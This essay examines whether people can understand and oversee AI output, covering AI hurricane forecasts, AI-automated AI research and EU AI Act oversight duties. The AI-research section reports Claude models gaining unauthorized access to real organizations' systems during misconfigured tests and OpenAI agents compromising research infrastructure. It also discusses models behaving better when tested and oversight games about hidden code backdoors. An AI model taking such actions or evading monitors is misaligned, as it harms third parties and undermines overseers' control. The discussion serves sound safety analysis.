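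But McGinn doesn't show that human minds are closed in this way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys can't even understand our questions, whereas people understand the question about consciousness quite well. People have also used mathematics to form many concepts, such as curved spacetime, that they could not have got from introspection or the senses alone. Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, it wouldn't follow that we can't understand an AI's proof or drug design. The AI mathematics of 2026 gives no clear example of a result closed to us, since experts are steadily making sense of the results they study.

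There is too little evidence to conclude that Deutsch is right. Even if he is, his claim does little to help a requirement that AI output stay learnable, because it puts no limit on how long the learning takes. Suppose experts are just keeping up with AI output that doubles every year, and new tutors then let them learn four times as fast. They would keep up for two more years and then fall behind, unless their learning speed also kept doubling. Technology that extended human memory and speed might allow that, but it would have to arrive before the results that people needed it to understand. A regulator who must decide this year whether to approve an AI-designed drug can't wait for an explanation that would take thirty years to learn.

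## Hurricane forecasts trusted for their record

Forecasters judge an AI model by the accuracy of its past forecasts, because they can't verify in advance that a hurricane will reach Florida on Friday. In mathematics, by contrast, Lean can establish that a theorem is true before anyone understands the proof. The US National Hurricane Center, which issues official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, began using AI models in its daily work in June 2025. The best of them, from Google DeepMind, has since predicted storms' paths more accurately than the Center's own experts, and its developers can't fully explain why it is so accurate.

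### How the model makes a forecast

A traditional weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere, solves the physical equations that govern air and heat to find the state a short time later, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast day. DeepMind's model also moves forward in steps from current conditions, but it replaces the equations with relationships learned from past weather. Researchers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

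The model takes less than a minute to make a 15-day forecast, so it can produce 1,000 scenarios for each storm. If 200 of them bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the estimated risk there is 20%.

DeepMind's model predicts a storm's strength using data points 28 kilometers apart, a much wider spacing than specialized hurricane models use, and a smaller version does well at 111 kilometers. Researchers had thought such predictions required a very detailed picture of the storm's core. Google DeepMind calls the full explanation for why coarser data is enough an open research question. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract unaided.

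The Center's specialists compare the model with several others and consult "consensus aids", which combine models' forecasts. One aid, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and corrects for that model's usual biases. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the Center added DeepMind's model to some of these aids in 2026. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that AI and physics models make different kinds of errors, which helps forecasters judge how uncertain a forecast is.

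### How accurate it has been

Every six hours during a storm, the Center forecasts the storm's position and wind speed at intervals up to five days ahead. After the season, analysts compare each forecast with their best reconstruction of what the storm did. The track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's center, and the intensity error is the difference between the predicted and actual wind speeds.

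Some storms are easier to predict than others, so analysts also calculate skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for tracks is a simple model that knows only how the storm is moving and how past storms behaved. For three-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025, its average error was 293.5 nautical miles. The official forecast's error was 81.4, a skill of 72%, and DeepMind's was 66.5, a skill of 77%. (A nautical mile is about 1.15 ordinary miles.)

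These figures come from the *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), which compares the forecasts on the same set of cases.

| Days ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
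| 4 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

(Average track errors in 2025, in nautical miles.)

DeepMind's model did better in most of these comparisons, but the samples are small. The five-day Atlantic figure comes from only 59 forecasts. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide much less information than forecasts for 59 separate storms would. On intensity, the model roughly matched the official forecast in the Atlantic and did somewhat worse in the eastern Pacific.

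In August 2026 DeepMind researchers published a paper in *Nature* that tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. The model's three-day forecasts were on average about as good as earlier models' two-day ones, a gain that had previously taken about a decade. Live forecasts are a stricter test than forecasts of past storms, because nobody can adjust a model to fit a storm that hasn't formed.

The model has passed that test too. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) uses Franklin's figures to report that, through September 6, the model beat the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days and did about as well as the official forecast on intensity. These figures combine the Atlantic and the Pacific. According to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), the Atlantic had no hurricane until October 7, so every hurricane in the comparison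 was in the Pacific.

The season's first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, reached Florida two days later. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the leading physics models forecast landfall too far west and at least a day too late. DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, three days ahead. As of mid-October, its track forecasts for the season as a whole were still more accurate than the official ones. The Center published its 2025 scores in March 2026, so official figures for 2026 will probably appear in spring 2027.

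The people who score the forecasts are not fully independent of the model. Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin co-wrote the *Nature* paper, as did Wallace Hogsett, who led the Center's adoption of AI and then founded the company that analyzed the Isaias forecasts. But they are measuring the distance between two points on a map, which leaves little room for favoritism and which other researchers can check. Their involvement would be a serious concern if they were judging something subjective, such as how well an essay reads.

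### Believing a forecast that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term epistemic opacity in his work on computer simulation. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the steps that affect whether its result is justified. He calls it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

Humphreys had ordinary simulations in mind, and physics-based weather models were already partly opaque in this sense. No forecaster can follow the billions of calculations behind one forecast. The models also can't represent every cloud, so scientists use approximate formulas for anything smaller than a grid cell, and errors from different formulas can cancel out or reinforce one another. So forecasters relied on these models, too, largely because of their record.

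Still, a physics model is less opaque than a neural network. Meteorologists know which equations it solves and what each formula represents, so they can suspect a particular part when a forecast fails. DeepMind's network has no part that its developers wrote to represent rainfall or friction, which makes its errors harder to diagnose but not more common. The physics models' forecasts for Isaias were badly wrong even though meteorologists understood the equations well.

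Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to simulations, arguing that people can be justified in trusting a result without following the process if they have good reasons to think the process is reliable. These reasons include tests of the software, expert knowledge and a history of success.

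Laurence BonJour raised a well-known objection to simpler forms of reliabilism. He imagined a clairvoyant named Norman who is reliably right but has no evidence that he has this power. BonJour thought it irrational for Norman to trust his visions. The Center is in a better position than Norman because its thousands of scored forecasts give it evidence about the model's reliability, even though it lacks insight into the model's reasoning.

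Deciding what the model is reliable at is harder. Every forecast belongs to many categories at once, such as five-day forecasts, Atlantic forecasts and forecasts of slow-moving storms, and a model may do well in one category and badly in another. For example, Lowry reports that in 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent tendency among AI models to underestimate storms' strength. A forecaster who trusted the European model on intensity because of its accurate track forecasts would have made a dangerous mistake.

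The scores exposed this weakness and helped people reduce it. In August 2026 the European centre introduced a correction to the model's output that, in tests on 2025 storms, cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size. So developers can sometimes repair a model by studying its errors, without working out what happens inside it.

### When a record is enough

A good record justifies trust only if outcomes are frequent enough for people to tell skill from luck. People must also score the forecasts quickly and publicly, so that a failing model can't keep its reputation for years. New cases must resemble those in the record. And because even a good model will sometimes fail, people need another forecast to fall back on.

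Everyday hurricane forecasting meets these conditions quite well. The National Hurricane Center issued 240 forecasts in the Atlantic and 298 in the eastern Pacific in 2025, each covering several lead times. A five-day forecast can be checked after five days, and the Center publishes a database of its official forecast errors going back to 1970. Forecasters also still have the physics models and their own judgment. An AI system whose failures are hidden or happen only once would have none of these advantages.

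Under these conditions, a rule that forecasters must understand the model before using it would do more harm than good. It would have kept the model out of the forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. Google DeepMind credits the model with helping the Center warn of Melissa's rapid strengthening and landfall. Hogsett says the Center's staff worked with partners to verify AI tools before using any of them for operational decisions, but the Center did not wait for an explanation of how the model works.

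### Rare storms and a changing climate

The record includes far fewer of the most dangerous storms. In *A Bittersweet Summary of the Exceptionally Quiet 2026 Hurricane Season*, Brian McNoldy (2026) counts 22 Atlantic hurricanes of Category 5, the strongest class, in 31 seasons. Three of them, including Melissa, came in 2025. The eastern Pacific had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2026.

Suppose the model had forecast all six without a serious failure. A model that failed on 39% of such storms would have about a 5% chance of forecasting six in a row without one, since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence would require 59 storms in a row without a serious failure. At the Atlantic's recent rate, that would take about 83 years. Including storms in other oceans would shorten the wait, as would testing the model on past storms that the developers had kept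 out of the training data.

Results from individual storms are encouraging. In slides on Melissa, NOAA, the Center's parent agency, ranks DeepMind's model as the top performer on the storm's track. The model matched or slightly beat the official forecast, which was unusually accurate. But one storm can't establish a failure rate, and people tend to remember a model's successes in famous storms.

The 2026 season also partly tested the model in unfamiliar conditions. WeatherNation reports that the combined strength and duration of storms in the eastern and central Pacific set a record. *One Factor Stands Out in Making 2026 One of the Least Active* (Lowry, 2026) reports that wind shear in the Atlantic, the change in wind with height that tears storms apart, was far higher than in any earlier season. The model's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones. This counts in its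 favor, but the record shear kept most Atlantic storms from forming, so there were few to forecast.

Climate change is making hurricanes stronger, wetter and slower, according to eNCA, so over the long term, relationships that an AI model learned from past weather may not hold. Physics models could have this problem too. The laws of physics will not change, but scientists adjust the models' approximate formulas to fit past observations. If AI forecasts got worse gradually, each season's scores would show the decline and developers could retrain the model. A sudden failure in a new kind of storm would be worse, because the scores would not show the problem before the disaster.

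### What forecasters still add

Hogsett said in the Q&A that the official forecast was more skillful and consistent than any single model. The 2025 scores contradict the claim about skill, at least for tracks, but the claim about consistency has more support. In an AFP report carried by eNCA, Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, said individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Forecasters usually wait to see whether a shift is a real trend before changing the forecast much, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a track that jumps every six hours.

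Forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than the official forecast, but at first its predicted track shifted far more from run to run. A program could smooth the output by averaging successive runs, so steadiness alone doesn't require a person. Deciding when to stop waiting and change the forecast more plausibly takes human judgment.

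Forecasters may also add the most when a storm strengthens quickly. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 caught more cases of rapid intensification (a rise in winds of at least 30 knots within a day) than the models in the comparison. Most of that period came before DeepMind's model entered use, so the result doesn't show that people still outperform it. Brown also points out that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, which an algorithm's track probabilities don't provide.

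However, the official forecast is becoming a less independent fallback. Specialists now see DeepMind's prediction before they make their own, so when the model is wrong, they may be wrong too. They could also lose practice, as the endoscopists in the earlier study appeared to. The Center could check for this by separately scoring forecasts that some specialists make without the AI models. If the gap between the two sets of forecasts kept growing, the Center would know how well its specialists could still forecast if the model failed.

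## AI research that its human supervisors may not be able to follow

Hurricane forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, but people who use AI to help build the next AI model may not discover a mistake for months. By then, the new model may be helping to build its own successor. Hughes and colleagues had self-improving AI in mind when they argued that people can supervise a system only if they can learn from what it produces.

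### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, with nobody stepping in. The figure was 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

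The agents may have improved less than these figures suggest, because researchers also changed what they delegated and may have learned to choose more suitable tasks. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, so the evidence about how well AI does research came partly from AI.

People still set the research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

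Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how AI assistance affected Anthropic's progress. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

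Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That may be a legitimate reason, but the public can't learn from the redacted evidence, however clearly it was explained.

### Less time to review more work

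In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour workdays). A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day on review would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. Much of that work is probably routine or abandoned, so nobody needs to read all of it, but researchers also have other work, which leaves them less than a full day for review.

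As agents need less help, researchers may follow their work less closely. OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Intervening takes time, but a researcher who corrects an agent halfway through a task has to find out what it is doing. Researchers may also learn less from one another. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them.

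Ordinary software companies already have trouble keeping up with review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents made coding more productive, but output rose less than the productivity gains would suggest. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. These firms were mostly checking whether code was good enough to use. It is harder for researchers to work out how a change will affect a future model's behavior.

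### Why nobody can state "this system is safe" as a theorem

Lean could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because people had already written the hypothesis in about twenty lines. Nobody has written an equivalent statement of the claim that an AI system is safe. To write one, somebody would have to define harm precisely and describe every situation in which the system might act, including how people would respond to it.

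Engineers can state some parts of safety exactly, and might prove, for example, that a program never opens a network connection. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of the company's models, reports that language models are making this kind of software verification feasible on a much larger scale. But a proof applies only to the software as the engineers described it, and their description may not match how the software is set up.

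*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines a similar problem in tests of Claude models. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In four incidents, the models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The scan missed another set of runs, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed those runs only while assembling transcripts for METR. It says it had relied on an AI agent's search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

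The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per flagged transcript, human review would have taken about 77 years of full-time work. The wider search was sensible, but people had to rely on Claude to look for Claude's misbehavior.

A company can still argue that its system is safe, but the argument is very different from a proof. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about the danger of misalignment, in which its models pursue goals the company did not intend. One claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four further claims, and in each it rates some version of the danger as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

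This can be sound reasoning, because several independent pieces of moderate evidence can add up to a strong case. But no program can establish that they are independent. If a model recognized that it was being tested and behaved better as a result, several pieces of evidence could fail together. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. Another of its eight claims is that it has considered the important ways harm could arise, and passing more tests can't establish that either.

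People who understood why an AI system behaves as it does could predict its behavior in situations nobody had tested. This is the main reason understanding matters more in AI research than in mathematics, where a correct proof already covers every case. A good track record justifies trust in hurricane forecasts, but it is a weaker substitute for understanding AI systems, because each new model differs from its predecessors and a serious failure may be hidden or irreversible.

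### Supervision across a gap in ability

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the capability gap between supervisor and system. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat it, and rated AI models on the Elo scale used for chess and Go players.

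Each model had one rating for general ability and others for its performance in the games. In this framework, a model below a certain level of general ability plays a game so badly that small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its rating in the game rises steadily with general ability until the model has mastered the game and extra ability no longer helps.

After validating the framework with a version of the simple game Nim, Engels and colleagues applied it to four oversight games. Mafia is a party game about identifying hidden enemies. In Debate, a judge must work out which of two opponents is defending the correct answer. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a flaw deliberately hidden in a program. Wargames simulates a conflict between an AI and its overseer.

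They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, people trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. As an illustration, suppose that the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer and that the task gives the overseer an advantage worth 400 points. If people divide the gap into n equal steps, the usual Elo formula gives the chance of success at each step as

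p = 1 / (1 + 10^((400/n − 400)/400))

The chance that every step succeeds is pⁿ.

| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 89% | 31% |

Two steps are best in this example, and ten are much worse than one. Without the overseer's advantage, even two steps would be worse than one.

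Engels and colleagues estimated how often nested oversight would succeed in the real games across a gap of 400 points in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. They were lower for larger gaps.

These figures do not measure the odds that a laboratory will keep control of its AI. The stronger player was always trying to win, whereas a real system may have no hidden aim. A laboratory can also restrict what a system can do and examine the same work several times. However, the researchers always knew who had won a game, and a real supervisor may never find out. Another discouraging sign is that Backdoor Code, the game most like reviewing an AI's research code, had one of the lowest success rates.

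Debate did best, and theorists have tried to establish when it should work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on this research, reviews proofs by Brown-Cohen and colleagues about debates between AI systems. Debate is meant to let a judge follow only the disputed step of a long argument. But an argument may be so tangled that even an honest opponent can't locate the flaw, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have studied conditions under which debate remains reliable despite such arguments. It is uncertain whether real research disputes meet those conditions.

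### What people can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks produce their behavior. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand a network fully by breaking it into meaningful components and describing how they interact, but has found this difficult to achieve. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December, the team says it now concentrates on safety work that may prove useful within 18 months. A Google DeepMind team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025).

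Anthropic's team has made more progress translating a model's internal activity into text. One of its methods uses what it calls natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress data and then rebuild it, and here the compressed version is text that people can read. An accurate reconstruction is evidence that the text kept the relevant information, but it doesn't guarantee that a reader will interpret the text correctly. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors, but Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

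Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives supervisors an easier source of information and a chance to object. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In AISI's tests, reported in iFeng's *AI Has Learned "Mental Arithmetic"* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take those students about six minutes.

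When a model solves a problem silently, a supervisor who reads only its written reasoning can miss more of how it reached its answer, though the silence isn't evidence of deception. Lindsey reports a similar increase in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the changes were happening "faster than we anticipated".

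METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They based that judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their review relied only on the company's own report.

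The limited capability of current models is a good reason for confidence, but automated research is meant to make models more capable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the risk from the July models to be low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Waiting until people understand

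It makes most sense to keep the learnability requirement where a mistake could spread. If an AI system introduced a subtle flaw into its successor's training, the successor might pass the flaw on while doing more of the research itself. People who had stopped following the work might not notice the flaw until they could no longer correct it. A delay would usually only postpone the benefits of faster research, but people might never regain control once they lost it.

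OpenAI admits in its September report that it does "not yet know how" to reach fully automated self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Any delay to give people time to understand a model would have to begin before its release. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. A rule that people must understand a model before its release would not have prevented this incident. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks are now emerging during development.

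The main objection is that restricted work moves elsewhere. In August, OpenAI limited Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have dangerous cybersecurity abilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analyzed. Increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the total barely changed. If only one company slowed down, its competitors could take over its lead in the same way.

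That is a strong reason to apply a rule to all models above a certain level of capability, and preferably to all companies. Delay could still help, because the substitute models may be less dangerous. A harder problem is deciding when the delay should end. OpenAI could resume training once it had strengthened its security, but nobody knows how long people would need to fully understand an advanced model, or whether they ever would. An indefinite delay would also hold back AI systems that might help with safety research.

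### Understanding only what matters for a decision

Supervisors may not need to understand everything about the research. To approve an agent's change to a training program, they might need to know what data the change affects and what behavior it rewards, but not why it makes the program 3% faster. Targeted understanding also suits current interpretability tools, which researchers can use to look for signs that a model is hiding its aims without first explaining how it writes French.

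But somebody has to choose the targets, and they will leave out dangers that nobody suspected, as tests do. Supervisors could partly compensate by studying a random sample of the work thoroughly. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes and people study 100 of them. If a bad habit affects 5% of the changes, the sample has over a 99% chance of including at least one example. If only ten changes contain a serious flaw, that chance falls to about 10%.

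Studying a random sample is therefore a good way to discover habits but a poor way to find rare sabotage. Even the better figure holds only if reviewers recognize the problem when they see it. Supervisors would still need tight limits on the few changes that could each do great damage.

This approach seems the most practical of the three for routine research. A reviewer should be able to predict what each change will do, explain how it could go wrong and identify evidence that would justify rejecting it, which requires much more than a readable summary of the change.

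### Letting AI supervise AI

AI supervisors can read far more than people can, and companies already depend on them. According to AISI, it is typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another. There is also some evidence that AI can make human supervisors better. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. These people did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without help.

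People may benefit less when they know little that the AI doesn't. *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues that evaluators' own knowledge probably contributed to earlier positive results, and that this advantage will shrink as models improve. In one of its experiments, participants became more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Checking an AI's work might therefore make a supervisor more confident in a mistake.

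AI supervisors also need supervision. Two models trained on similar data or in similar ways might overlook the same problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude, which may catch errors but can't count as independent evidence that Claude is safe. A company that had people approve an AI's verdict they couldn't question would satisfy the wording of a learnability requirement but not its purpose.

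AI supervision is more convincing when it points people to something they can check, such as a specific line of code or an unexplained network connection. Laboratories could also plant known flaws in research code and measure how often their AI supervisors find them. This test would identify weak supervisors, but it would be a less reliable measure of whether they can catch flaws that only a more capable system could devise.

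## European law's demand that overseers understand the AI they supervise

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how closely people follow their agents' research. In other areas, the European Union has made some understanding of AI a legal duty. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it, and its deployer is the organization that uses it.

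### What people have to understand

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also describe how the system can help explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system offers no such help apparently has nothing to describe.

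According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to notice when it behaves abnormally. They must also be able to interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

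The original proposal was more demanding. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, a 2021 guide to applying the proposal, quotes it as requiring overseers to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a system. Even that version required them to know only what the system can and cannot do, not how it reaches each result.

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets anyone significantly harmed by a decision ask the deployer what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers most uses in Annex III, but only where no other EU law already provides it.

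For example, a bank employee who oversees a credit-scoring system might need to know that its scores are less accurate for people with short credit histories, but would not need to know how the model turned one applicant's data into a score of 540. Hughes and colleagues proposed a different requirement, that people learn from what a system produces. The employee could satisfy Article 14 and review 10,000 scores without learning anything about why people repay loans. Hurricane forecasters have a similar understanding of DeepMind's model, since they know where it has done well but not why.

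### Which duties apply in December 2026

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several of these duties.

| Duty or right | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Staff AI literacy (Article 4) | February 2, 2025 | In force, but weaker since July 27, 2026 |
| Explanation of decisions (Article 86) | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
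| Articles 13 and 14, for uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for products under Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates for high-risk systems. According to the Omnibus, the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies may keep selling and using the systems in the meantime, so the delay gives institutions more time to prepare but does not slow AI to a pace that people can follow.

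Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the general start date of August 2, 2026, in place. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify uses in Annex III as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the article yet.

People have an older right to an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organization, describes a woman whom an algorithm rated too unreliable for a small phone contract. The company refused to explain, partly to protect its trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that it had to explain the procedure and principles behind the result in an intelligible form. But the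 right covers only automated decisions, so it may not help someone if a bank employee looked at a score and then rejected their application.

The duty to understand AI that most clearly applies in December 2026 is therefore Article 4, on AI literacy. Since July it has required providers and deployers only to support their staff's AI literacy, and they need not guarantee "any specific level" of it in anyone. The reasons given in the Omnibus are that a strict duty didn't suit every organization and burdened small companies. That may be true, but a company could now comply by running a course that taught its staff very little.

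### Whether the weaker demand makes sense

A rule that overseers must understand a system's capacities and limitations can still work if AI becomes much more capable, because people can test how accurate a system is, and for which groups, however complicated it becomes. If the law instead required overseers to follow how the system reached each result, it would rule out most neural networks or encourage providers to supply plausible explanations that nobody could check.

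Knowing a system's limitations also helps overseers decide where to look. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong, 30 of them among the 100 applicants with short credit histories. An overseer who knows about this weakness can study those 100 files carefully and might find most of the mistakes.

But Article 14 also expects overseers to be able to reject the output "in any particular situation", and general knowledge helps much less with that. An overseer who knew only that 5% of 1,000 decisions were wrong, and reversed 50 at random, would on average correct 2.5 mistakes and overturn 47.5 correct decisions, leaving 95 wrong decisions instead of 50. To do better, the overseer needs separate information about the case, such as a payslip that contradicts the income in the file.

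This gets harder as systems improve. Developers will tend to fix the weaknesses they know about, so more of the remaining mistakes will be ones that the instructions don't mention. The overseer's judgment may also be worse than the system's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the common models of human oversight all assume a classifier that hands its output to a person. An agent that takes hundreds of steps on its own doesn't fit this pattern.

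Article 14 requires a sensible level of understanding for deciding where to use a system and when to withdraw it. That level is too low for catching individual mistakes by a system that outperforms its overseer, or for supervising AI research, where people need to know how a change could go wrong. Lawmakers were probably right to drop the word "fully", since nobody could have complied with it, but the weaker rule offers less protection.

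### How well overseers catch mistakes

Much of the evidence on human oversight predates the AI Act. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Another 14 emphasize that officials have discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none of the seven defines that word. A government agency can avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the algorithm recommends.

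Green also reviewed research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people usually can't provide the protection these policies assume. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But child welfare staff in one Pennsylvania county managed to override many of an algorithm's errors. Most of these tools were much simpler than current AI, so the studies are better evidence about people's habits than about how hard it is to oversee today's systems.

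The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit the replies before "sending" them, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained.

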